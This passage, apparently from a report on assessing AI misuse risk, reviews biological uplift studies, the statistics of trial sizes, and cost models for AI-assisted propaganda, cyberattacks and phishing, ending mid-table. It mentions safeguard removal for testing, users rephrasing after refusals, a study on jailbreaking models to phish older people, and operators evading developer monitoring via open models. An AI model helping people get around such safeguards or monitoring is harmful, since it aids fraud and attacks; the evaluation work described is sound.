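Open release also helps defenders, who can adapt a model to their own systems and run it without sending sensitive data to another company. Tse and colleagues therefore count society's resilience when they set a threshold, so the same model could be acceptable in a well-defended society but too dangerous in a badly defended one. Such a threshold is hard to apply to a model that people can download anywhere. A developer who judges the risk by conditions in a country with good hospitals and well-funded security teams will underestimate it for countries without them.

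A developer can at least delay releasing a model's weights, which is irreversible. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first had vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access through a hosted service, and released the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. This gives testers time to compare the new model with what is already available while the developer can still withhold the weights. The comparison should name the open-weight model used as the baseline and give the date, because the next open release may make the comparison obsolete.

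## Measuring whether the model helps

Once evaluators have chosen a baseline, they have to test whether people do better with the model than without it. The cheapest way to start is to ask a few experts to question the model. The most informative way is to have a large group of beginners work in a laboratory for weeks and give half of them the model. Biologists have tried both, as well as several methods in between, and some of their results appear to contradict each other because they measured things so differently.

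| Method | What a worrying result shows | What a reassuring result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Experts probe the model | The model can produce something that an expert finds useful | These experts, with these prompts, got little out of it |
| Question benchmark | The model has knowledge that the actor may lack | The model probably can't supply that knowledge, if the testers tried hard enough to get it |
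| Agent task | The model can finish one piece of computer work by itself | It can't yet finish that piece with the tools it had |
| Uplift study on paper | People write better answers or plans with the model | The model adds little to such people's planning, if the study was large enough |
| Uplift study with physical work | People get further in the laboratory with the model | The model adds little for such people in the time they had, again if the study was large enough |

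Only the last two methods compare people who have the model with people who don't, so only they measure uplift. The others can still make a trial unnecessary if the model clearly fails them. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, points out that companies could rely on such failures only until around 2025, when models began to outscore biologists on most of the question sets.

### Letting experts probe the model

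Experts can follow up a promising answer, try another approach when the model gets stuck, and notice dangers that nobody had written a test for. In April 2026, Anthropic reported an exercise in which more than a dozen specialists tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with help from a version of Claude Mythos Preview without its safeguards. They rated the model's uplift from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could provide). The median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3 and nobody gave it a 4.

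Anthropic treats a median rating of 2 as a meaningful sign that a model can help people make known weapons. For new weapons, it looks for a rating of 4 from at least a third of the experts. Setting cut-offs like these makes it harder to explain away an awkward result. But the ratings are opinions, and the experts who gave them hadn't done the same task without the model. Several experts noticed that the model seemed most helpful on the subjects they knew least about, and one warned that people may fail to spot its mistakes outside their own field.

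Experts' opinions also vary a lot, so a model can look harmless if only one expert is asked. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, two chemistry experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a 0.

### Benchmarks and agent tasks

A benchmark gives a score in place of an expert's opinion. One of the best known in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions, some with images, about why laboratory procedures go wrong. Respondents must pick out every true statement in a list, so guessing rarely works. Experts average about 22%, even with time to look things up, while Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58%.

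That is a big gap, but specialists wrote the questions in technical language and included the relevant details. A beginner whose cells have just died may not know which details matter. The questions can also be tidier than real laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks that use raw experimental data, partly because benchmarks built from published charts and images may miss the ambiguity of everyday results.

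Automatic marking can also be unreliable. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model must design DNA that could get past suppliers' screening and still work. Anthropic now doubts the scores, because the marking can pass a design that would never produce a working virus and fail one that might. It plans to retire the test.

Agent tasks come closer to real work because the model has to finish a job using software tools. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compared agents with biologists who had PhDs and at least two years of coding experience, on three technical steps that can be done on a computer. The agents matched or beat the biologists on well-documented procedures, but their results were more mixed on tasks that needed creativity. For the documented steps, an assessor can reasonably treat a lack of computer skills as only a minor barrier for anyone with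 a good agent. The test doesn't show whether that person could complete the other steps needed to cause harm.

An agent may also fail a test because the test didn't elicit knowledge it has. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) contains 20 tasks built from the records of real drug discovery and genomics projects. Each agent saw only the information the laboratory had at the time and had to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. But one-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the knowledge they needed and hadn't applied it.

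The score without hints is a better guide to what a novice would get from the model, because a novice probably couldn't supply the hints. An experienced scientist could supply them easily, so the score with hints is closer to what a specialist would get. Developers usually try to get the highest score they can. For Mythos Preview's automated tests, Anthropic gave the model tools, studied its failures, rewrote the prompts and reported the best result from several versions of the model. That is a sensible way to look for an upper limit on capability, but the result may be a poor guide to what a typical user would get.

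### Uplift studies on paper

In the simplest uplift study, researchers randomly divide people into two groups, give one group the model, and have someone grade everyone's work without knowing who had the model. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may differ from those who don't. In a within-subjects design, each person does some tasks with the model and others without it. This requires fewer people because each person serves as their own comparison.

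The 2023 MIT classroom exercise had no comparison group, but two studies in early 2024 did. In one, RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had small teams plan a fictional attack over several weeks. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two chatbots. Expert judges scored how workable the plans were. Teams with one chatbot scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored slightly higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, meaning chance could easily have produced it.

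This study provided decent evidence that the chatbots of 2023 didn't transform attack planning. It couldn't rule out a moderate effect, because its 36 participants worked in teams of three and produced only 12 plans. The teams also used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help, so the result reflected both the models' abilities and their safeguards.

OpenAI dealt with both problems in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). It recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, and used a research version of GPT-4 that refused fewer requests. On a ten-point scale, access to the model raised the accuracy of answers by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, and completeness by 0.82 and 0.41 respectively. None of these differences was statistically significant under the stricter threshold OpenAI used because the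 study measured several outcomes.

The stricter standard reduces false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss. The psychologist Gary Marcus and others reasonably objected that this is the wrong trade-off for a study of catastrophic risk, where missing a real effect is worse than raising a false alarm. The fairest reading of the 2024 result is that there was perhaps a small benefit, but many people took it to mean there was none.

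By 2026 the effect on written tasks was much easier to see. Scale AI and SecureBio ran *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, where "in silico" means on a computer. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between having models and having only the internet. Another 47 people, who had scientific training and could program, each worked either with models or with only the internet, typically on one longer task. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

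The headline result is that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. (Such an interval gives the range of values that fit the data reasonably well.) However, 4.16 is an odds ratio, and people easily misread those. The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If novices with only the internet are right 5% of the time, their odds are 5/95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to a chance of

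0.219 / (1 + 0.219) ≈ 18%.

The study reports a rise in correct answers from about 5% to just over 17%, or about three and a half times as many. That is a big improvement, but even with the models' help, the novices got most of the questions wrong.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, while the experts scored 22.2%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. Models made no clear difference on one of the eight benchmarks, where the researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper. On that benchmark, the group without models did at least as well (58% compared with 53%). The researchers suspect that models had mainly been helping people find the right literature, although mistakes in the setup and some refusals also make that result harder to interpret.

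Models working alone often did better than the novices using them. On one molecular biology benchmark, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with access to models scored 25%. Some novices evidently overruled correct answers or asked poor questions. Most tried to check what the models told them, which is normally good practice but doesn't help much if the person checking knows less than the model. An assessor who studies only people using chatbots could therefore underestimate the risk from someone who hands the whole task to an agent.

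Anthropic has tested people with more training. To evaluate Mythos Preview, it asked biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons to write, within 16 hours, a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each procedure for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the attempt. Nobody produced a complete procedure, but those written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those written with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos group also did significantly better than a group with only the internet.

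Anthropic's cut-off for a notable result was an average below 1.8 critical failures. A rough calculation shows why the number needs to be so low. Suppose, unrealistically, that the 18 points are equally difficult and independent. At an average of 4.3 failures, the chance of getting any one point right is 13.7/18, or 76%, so the chance of getting all 18 right is 0.76¹⁸, or about 0.7%. At 6.6 failures it is about 0.03%, and at 1.8 it is about 15%. Going from 6.6 to 4.3 therefore makes a flawless procedure more than 20 times as likely, but still very rare. These figures are not forecasts, because real mistakes tend to cluster and a skilled user would catch some of them in the laboratory.

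The groups were small, with 12 people using Mythos Preview, ten using Opus 4.6 and six using only the internet. Opus 4.6 users also did worse than users of its predecessor, Opus 4.5, who averaged 5.6 failures. Opus 4.5 may have been better for this, but its users also had four days instead of three to fit in their 16 hours, and with ten people in each group, one or two weak participants could account for a good part of the difference.

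### The laboratory trial

None of these studies involved laboratory work. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the first large trial that did, in the summer of 2025. Earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer, or were short. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Researchers assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 used the internet with AI tools blocked, including the AI answers in search results. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

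The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

Nine successes in total are too few to support much of a conclusion about whether models help in the laboratory, though people have quoted those two percentages as evidence that they don't. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit a model that cuts the success rate by three quarters about as well as they fit one that multiplies it by two and a half.

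The other results lean towards a modest benefit. In the model group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The researchers also combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

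Even so, the trial changed minds. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to complete the core tasks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents' forecasts of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the results and each other's estimates. METR thinks the trial was also valuable for showing how well novices do without AI, which experts had disagreed about for years.

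### Why the two kinds of study disagree

The paper study found a 3.5-fold improvement, while the best estimate from the laboratory is 1.4-fold. Small samples can't fully explain the difference, because even the top of the laboratory range is below 3.5.

Part of the difference arises because a higher starting success rate leaves less room for improvement. Without AI, 55.3% of the internet group grew cells, so the largest possible improvement on that task was 1.8-fold (1/0.553). The success rate on the questions in the paper study started at 5%, which left room for a 20-fold improvement. Comparing differences in percentage points is often safer. Models added about 12 points in the paper study and about 13 in cell growing.

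The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, such as how to keep a sample sterile or what healthy cells look like. The novices' preference for YouTube fits this, since people pick up such skills more easily by watching. But the cell-growing result is harder to explain this way. Researchers had expected the task to be hard because it depends on practical skill, yet novices did much better at it than anyone predicted, with or without AI.

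A later analysis of the transcripts suggests that bad advice caused much of the failure. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND, focused on the task of joining pieces of DNA. Before starting the practical work, participants had to choose the right pieces from a bank of 17 and pick a suitable method, a step done entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who ordered materials had chosen correctly. Only 12 succeeded, so the other 44 appeared to have failed at the bench.

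However, many of the 56 had ordered several pieces, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded from the laboratory notebooks that only 29 people had made their last attempt with a combination of pieces and a method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, which is 41%, about twice the 21% from the original count. This probably overestimates how well an average novice would do with correct instructions, because the people who found a workable plan may also have been more careful. But it does mean that many of the failures came before hands-on skill could make any difference.

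Better chatbots could make more of a difference if wrong advice was a large part of the obstacle, but they wouldn't change much if the main obstacle was poor manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The researchers expect that future trials could find more uplift.

The novices also didn't make full use of the models. About 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have been the quickest way to explain it. Heavier users did no better at growing cells than lighter ones. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think them less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

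### What newer models have shown

The evidence on models released since the trial comes mostly from paper exercises and tests of the models themselves. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes models as better than PhD-level biologists at troubleshooting and increasingly able to write workable plans for parts of laboratory work. Anthropic now treats its leading models as able to help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons. It calls this judgement conservative because it finds it hard to be confident about whether a model has passed that threshold.

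It doesn't think models can replace the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons. In the tests of Mythos 5.1, biologists who had also tried its predecessor rated the new model equal or worse. Reviewers found scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, and doses that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew enough to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward.

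The newest results show a big gain in speed and a much smaller one in quality. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's November report on Mythos 5.2, in which teams had 16 hours to work on a research scenario. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model. Their equivalent estimate for work done with Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. At eight hours a day, 15 days is 120 hours, so the teams using Mythos 5.2 worked about seven and a half times as fast as they would have without it. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and nobody did the task without the model to check the graders' 15-day estimate.

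Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision that the model falls short of the higher threshold, but he isn't convinced that this way of testing would warn of a sudden jump in advance. His doubt seems right, because each exercise shows how far people got with the current model and the current way of using it, and someone may find a better way a week later.

No published trial on Active Site's scale appears to have tested 2026 models in a laboratory. METR says this is because such trials don't fit companies' schedules. A developer may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and setting up Active Site's trial took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from any one release, and using them to check what the results of cheaper tests mean. It adds that this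 only works for releases a developer can reverse, which rules out open-weight models.

Money is a smaller obstacle to running trials than one might expect, because benchmarks can be expensive too. The trial cost $1.9 million, which falls between METR's estimates of about $400,000 for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark (unrelated to the LabBench of Reilly and colleagues). Testers can reuse a benchmark on every new model, but not for long if models outgrow it within months.

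### How many people a study needs

Active Site planned for success rates of 19% and 40%, which groups of about 75 people would have been large enough to distinguish. The actual rates were around 6%, and at that level groups of the same size provide little evidence about whether the model helps.

The standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

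where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model. The 7.85 comes from two conventions, a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. That second figure is the study's *power*. To tell 5% from 10%, the calculation is

7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 432.

A study needs about 430 people per group, or more than 860 in total, to reliably detect that a model has doubled the success rate from 5% to 10%. At Active Site's average cost of about $12,400 per participant, that would come to nearly $11 million, though probably less in practice because many of the costs are fixed. Small studies can reliably detect only very large effects, such as an increase from 5% to 25%, which would take about 46 people per group.

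Active Site's researchers calculated that a trial the size of theirs would have only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, an effect that most people would consider alarming.

A result of zero is also less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose 30 people try something with a model's help and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 10%, the chance of 30 failures in a row would be

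0.9³⁰ ≈ 4%.

After n failures and no successes, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Thirty straight failures would be unlikely at a true rate of nearly 10%, but not unlikely enough to rule that rate out, and it takes 300 to bring the limit down to 1%. The rule is rough for very small groups. When Anthropic asked ten biologists to write catastrophic plans with Mythos Preview, the graders judged none of the plans both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. By itself, that count is compatible with a true rate of about 26%. How badly the plans failed is better evidence, because ten plans that each needed one small correction would be much more worrying than ten that made no sense.

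Researchers can learn more from the same number of people by measuring partial progress, as Active Site did with its 22 steps. But the model may speed people through the early steps and still leave them stuck at the same place as people without it. A within-subjects design also helps, but even if ten people answer hundreds of questions, the next ten might benefit much more or much less.

### Reading a study critically

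A small sample is the easiest weakness to check for, but it is often not the most important. The three main studies from 2026 differ in nearly every other respect.

| | *LLM Novice Uplift* | *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance* | Anthropic's virus procedure study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 non-scientists, 47 people with science and programming backgrounds | 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates | Biologists with PhDs but no weapons background |
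| What the comparison group could use | Internet, with AI search answers turned off | Internet, with AI blocked and no posting of questions | Internet |
| Safeguards | On | Safety filters off | Removed |
| Time | Up to 13 hours on a task | Up to 156 hours | 16 hours |
| What counted as success | Right answers | A working laboratory result | Few critical errors in a written procedure |

The participants should resemble one of the actors in the threat model. Undergraduates in Boston are a fair stand-in for a bright amateur acting alone, but a poor one for a state laboratory or a group that already includes a trained biologist. METR wants researchers to start piloting studies of expert teams now, but admits that these will be much harder because experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define.

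How much a model appears to help depends on what the comparison group can use. Active Site stopped its internet group from asking questions on forums or by email, to prevent outside help. A real novice could do both, so the restriction probably makes models look slightly more useful than they are. Models look less useful if people in the comparison group use AI despite the rules. Four people in the internet group admitted occasionally using AI for study, though leaving them out didn't change any conclusions.

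Whether a study should leave safeguards on depends on what it is meant to measure. Switching them off shows what the model could do for someone who gets around them or uses a similar model without any, while leaving them on tests the product as sold. The Scale AI and SecureBio team left them on and reported that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming them. That figure is based on what participants happened to write in their answers, so it may include people who met a refusal, rephrased the question and never mentioned it. Anthropic found that even the version of its model without safeguards occasionally refused, or did worse than it could have, on a small share of harmful biology tasks. Researchers who don't notice those refusals could mistake them for a lack of ability.

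Limited practice and time usually lead a study to underestimate the danger. Active Site gave every participant four hours of training in using models. A determined person could spend months learning, and might also get better software that somebody else had built on the same model, which would help without any learning. Paid volunteers also stop when the study ends. But they turn up on schedule and have nothing to fear from the police, which could make a study overestimate the danger.

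### Stand-ins for dangerous work

The most realistic test would be to ask people to make a weapon, which would be unethical and almost certainly illegal. Every study therefore uses a substitute, and the choice of substitute affects the result.

Active Site used a harmless virus that is common in gene therapy research. It also kept the tasks separate, so nobody completed a whole project, and made some tasks simpler than the real work. An ethics board approved the plan. A separate group of specialists in virology, biosecurity and national security authorised publication after considering whether the results would be dangerous to publish. Two of the funders, including the AI industry's Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative in that group. The funders had input into the design but no authority over it.

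Written plans are another substitute. Researchers can produce them safely if they keep them secret, but someone has to judge, without trying the plans, whether they would work. Anthropic stresses that even a perfect score on its virus procedure test would leave a significant gap between writing a procedure and carrying it out in a laboratory.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic tried a defensive task that needs similar skills. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to work out how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell them from the generalist teams, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants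 who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Because all five teams had the model, the exercise shows that generalists can come close to specialists when both use it, but not how well either group would have done without it.

Testing a model on a defensive task instead of an attack lets researchers publish more and recruit more easily, but attack and defence may not need the same abilities. Someone protecting crops can consult colleagues and order supplies openly, while an attacker has to work in secret and then spread what they produce.

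Substitutes also tend to leave out the barriers that a model can't remove. Active Site's participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory with a stocked storeroom. A novice outside the trial would have to find the money, buy the equipment and avoid suspicion, so the trial may overstate what such a person could achieve. But that person could also take longer than the trial's eight weeks and use a better model. METR, which helped run the trial, says nobody yet knows whether such studies overestimate or underestimate how much models would help in the real world.

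## Judging whether the model makes the harm cheaper

Uplift studies usually give everyone the same task and count how many people succeed. That suits a harm that hardly anyone can commit, but works less well for fraud. Plenty of people can already write a convincing scam email, so a model that writes equally convincing ones may show no uplift in such a study, even if it takes seconds where a person takes half an hour and so lets the same criminal send far more. For harms that people already commit, the assessor needs to know how much more harm they can do with the same money, time and skill.

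Cost also lets us compare different kinds of help. A tool that is faster, more reliable or usable by a lower-paid worker reduces the cost of each success. As Goldstein and Sastry point out, attackers are unlikely to adopt an expensive, unreliable tool that produces malware no better than what they already have. Cost is a less useful measure for actors who can't complete some step at any price, or for a state that will pay whatever a priority operation needs.

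### The cost of a usable item

A simple model covers most cases where people use AI to produce something in quantity, such as posts, emails or fake profiles:

cost per usable item = (g + r) / u + D

where g is the cost of generating one item, r is the cost of having a person review it, u is the share that turn out usable, and D is the expected loss from detection for each usable item.

Take some illustrative figures. A human-written item costs $10. A model's item costs $0.01 to generate and $1 to review, and half are usable. Leaving detection aside, each usable item costs

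(0.01 + 1) / 0.5 = $2.02,

a saving of about 80%. If the model became free, the cost would fall by another two cents. If the reviewer worked twice as fast, it would fall by a dollar. The price that developers charge for a model is therefore often the least important number in the calculation.

Suppose that one output in 1,000 leads the developer to close the operator's account, and that replacing the account costs $20. Each usable item requires two outputs, so D is 2 × 0.001 × $20 = $0.04. To cancel the saving, about one output in five would have to lead to a closure. The cost estimate for human writers also needs a figure for D, since they can go to the police.

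Writing is usually only part of the operation. If it accounts for a fifth of the budget, the full cost per item is $50 with a human writer and $42.02 with the model, a saving of about 16%. The same budget therefore buys 19% more items.

Lowering the cost of each item doesn't always lower the cost of causing harm, either. If 2% of the human-written items succeed, each success costs $2,500. If only 1.5% of the model's items succeed, each success costs about $2,800, and the operator would save money by keeping the writers.

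### Musser's analysis of influence operations

This approach comes from *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023). Musser compared propagandists who write short social media posts themselves with those who review a model's drafts. Public information about what propagandists earn is scarce, so he gave each input a wide range.

| Input | Range | Basis |
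|---|---|---|
| Writer's hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 | Job adverts and press reports on Russian operations |
| Posts written per hour | 5 to 25 | The same reports |
| Speed of reviewing compared with writing | 2 to 10 times as fast | Studies of programmers using AI |
| Cost of generating a post | $0.0006 to $0.024 | Developers' prices in 2023 |
| Time lost each time the developer detects misuse | Half an hour to two hours | Musser's own assumption |

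Because generating drafts costs so little, as a rule of thumb the model saves money if reviewing a draft is more than 1/u times as fast as writing one, where u is the fraction of drafts that are usable. If reviewing is four times as fast as writing, for instance, more than one draft in four has to be usable.

Musser ran the calculation with 10,000 random combinations of inputs. On average, the model began to save money once about 25% of its drafts were usable, with a 95% range from 12% to 51%. If 75% were usable, a campaign of ten million posts would save about $3 million (range $430,000 to $9.4 million), or roughly two thirds of its writing costs.

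He also estimated what a developer gains by monitoring its users. Each detection costs the operator about $7 in lost time. Monitoring makes almost no difference if the developer detects fewer than one output in 1,000. The developer would have to detect around 4% of outputs to push the operator back to human writers, again assuming that 75% of outputs are usable.

Monitoring adds much less to an operator's costs if the operator can download another model. When an open model is 90% as reliable as the monitored one, even ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts, because beyond that point the operator switches. Musser also estimates that monitoring adds $740,000 when the open model produces usable posts 70% of the time and the monitored one 75%. That figure looks like a mistake, because this open model is a closer substitute, so monitoring should add less. His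 own formula gives about $100,000.

Few propagandists would save money by training a model from scratch. Training costs $4.6 million, so it would be cheaper than adapting an existing open model only for campaigns of more than about 410 million posts. By one estimate, the Chinese government posts 448 million comments a year, but these are written by many separate officials, none of whom would post enough to recover the investment.

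The analysis leaves out the cost of running fake accounts, which may exceed the cost of writing. It also leaves out any improvement in quality, so it could understate how attractive a model is to people writing in a foreign language. And it assumes that propagandists want to save money, which may not be true of a department whose status depends on its headcount.

Several of Musser's inputs have changed since 2023. Generation is now cheaper, and *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of a whole personalised email at $0.002 to $0.004. This has little effect on the cost of a post. At the midpoints of Musser's ranges, with 75% of drafts usable, a post costs 9.4 cents, and free generation would reduce that only to 8.1 cents.

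The share of usable drafts and the speed of review matter more, and both seem to have improved. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, judged that 71% of their model's emails needed no changes, up from 25% a year earlier. Researching and writing such an email by hand took them 34 minutes, while checking and correcting the model's version took between three and four and a half minutes, roughly 8 to 13 times as fast. These figures are around the top of Musser's range, though they are for emails and not propaganda posts. In the Rybar case, six of the seven posts ChatGPT wrote appeared on X. Open models have also come closer to the best closed ones, which further weakens monitoring. The wage figures date from 2014 to 2022 and come almost entirely from Russia, so anyone assessing a different operation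 should replace them.

### Pricing the steps of a cyber attack

A cyber attack has several quite different steps, and an assessor needs to estimate the cost of each one separately. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind set out a way to do this in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. (Their lead author is not the Rodriguez who analysed the laboratory trial.) They borrow the idea from inflation statistics, in which economists track the price of a fixed basket of goods. An assessor could likewise track the cost of a fixed basket of attacks as models improve.

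They examined more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyber attacks, along with Google's records of security breaches. The figure includes unsuccessful attempts, and many were as modest as asking for help with a script. From this material they chose seven common types of attack for the basket, including phishing, malicious software and attacks that use previously unknown flaws.

They then looked for bottlenecks. Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated the working days and direct expenses needed to repeat each phase of 13 famous attacks, such as Stuxnet, WannaCry and the Equifax breach, without AI. The experts assumed that a Google security specialist of middling skill did the work. The researchers converted the days to money at $500,000 a year and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

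| Phase | Average share of the cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance: studying the target | 19.2% | 7 |
| Weaponisation: preparing the malicious tools | 35.9% | 9 |
| Delivery: getting them to the target | 8.3% | 4 |
| Exploitation: using a flaw to gain access | 9.8% | 4 |
| Installation: keeping a foothold | 3.2% | 2 |
| Command and control: directing the compromised system | 6.4% | 3 |
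| Actions on objectives: stealing data, for example | 17.6% | 5 |

On these averages, a model that halved the cost of weaponisation would save an attacker about 18% of the total cost, while one that made installation free would save 3%. The shares are rough, and a single attack, SolarWinds, raised the last of the averages from 11.0% to 17.6%. The 10% threshold for a bottleneck is also somewhat arbitrary, because dividing an attack into more phases leaves fewer of them above it. A gang that pays its programmers much less than Google does would spend a larger share of its budget on equipment and bought-in services.

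The last stage tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on the bottlenecks. The model solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges. It did best at avoiding detection (40%) and writing malicious software (30%), and worst at gathering information (11%) and exploiting flaws (6%). Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the AI of the time mainly made attackers faster and let them do more, without giving them breakthrough abilities. They also noted that most tests concentrate on exploiting flaws and neglect evasion. The complaint is fair, but they link evasion mainly to installation and to command and control, which together make up less than a tenth of the average cost. The 30% score in writing malicious software may matter more, since it bears on the most expensive phase.

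None of this measures a fall in cost. The framework calls for a "cost differential score" based on things like how long a task takes with and without the model, but the published results are success rates and a colour-coded chart of potential savings. Success rates are hard to convert into savings because models tend to solve the tasks that experts find quick. Suppose, for illustration, that an expert needs one, two, ten and 50 hours for a challenge in each of the four grades of difficulty. The whole set would then take 898 hours, and the 11 challenges that the model solved would take 100. The model would have done only 11% of the work by solving 22% of the challenges, and half of that work would be the one hard challenge it solved.

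The scores are from early 2025 and are far below what a model like Astra can achieve. The expert survey is less outdated because it describes what the attacks cost without AI. An assessor could use the survey's shares as the baseline, rerun the tests with a current model, and record how many hours and how much money the model saves.

### What the phishing experiments found

Phishing has better data because researchers can send harmless phishing emails to real people and count who clicks. Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, who agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, and divided them into four groups of about 25. The first group got an ordinary scam email, and 12% clicked on the link. The second got an email written by human experts, and 54% clicked. For the third, an AI tool looked up each person online and wrote a personal email with no human help,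 and 54% also clicked. For the fourth, people checked and corrected the tool's emails, which raised the figure only to 56%.

The groups were too small to show that the model equalled the experts. With about 25 people in each, the true gap between them could be more than 25 percentage points in either direction. The comparison also wasn't quite like for like, because the experts wrote one email to suit the whole group, while the tool wrote a different one for each person.

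The difference in cost is much harder to dismiss. The 34 minutes of manual work per target comes to about $3 at the average Russian wage the researchers used, or $19 at the American one. The tool's processing cost about four cents. The manual timing covered only four targets, but even a large error would leave a wide gap.

Heiding and colleagues went on to estimate profits. They assumed that a successful scam brings in $136 and that 2.35% of clicks lead to one. With the lower wage, a scammer who wrote by hand would lose $2 an hour, while one who used the tool would make about $95. Their figures also show which victims are worth attacking. An attack breaks even when the victim's money, multiplied by the chance of getting it, equals the cost:

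minimum worthwhile victim = cost per email / (click rate × conversion rate)

The cost estimate allows half an hour for an expert's email and one minute for the tool's. Including wages, sending and processing, the expert's email costs about $2.75 and the tool's about $0.14.

- By hand: 2.75 / (0.542 × 0.0235) ≈ $216
- With the tool: 0.14 / (0.538 × 0.0235) ≈ $11

At $136, the average victim is well worth an automated email but not a handmade one. The conversion rate is the weakest input, because the researchers had to borrow it from legitimate marketing, and real scams may have a much lower one. They also left out the time it takes to turn a click into money. But a different conversion rate would change both thresholds by the same factor, so the tool would still make it profitable to target people with about a nineteenth as much money.

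The researchers estimate that they spent 260 hours building the tool, time worth about $16,000. A scammer would recover that cost after roughly 10,000 targets, or 54,000 at the lowest conversion rate the researchers considered.

Later studies support the finding about cost more strongly than the claim that models match experts. *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams*, on Schneier on Security, describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 did much worse than an expert method. SecurityWeek reports that in Hoxhunt's tests, AI emails went from 31% less effective than those of human experts in 2023 to 24% more effective by March 2025, though Hoxhunt sells anti-phishing training. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 model-written emails to 108 older volunteers, 12 of whom clicked, but sent no human-written emails for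 comparison.

The best test so far is *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, which had about 7,700 participants. According to BIFOLD, a German research institute, automatically personalising an email cost about $0.03. Phishing Tackle, a security training company, reports the click rates for each type of email.

| Experiment | People | Model-written emails | Human-written emails |
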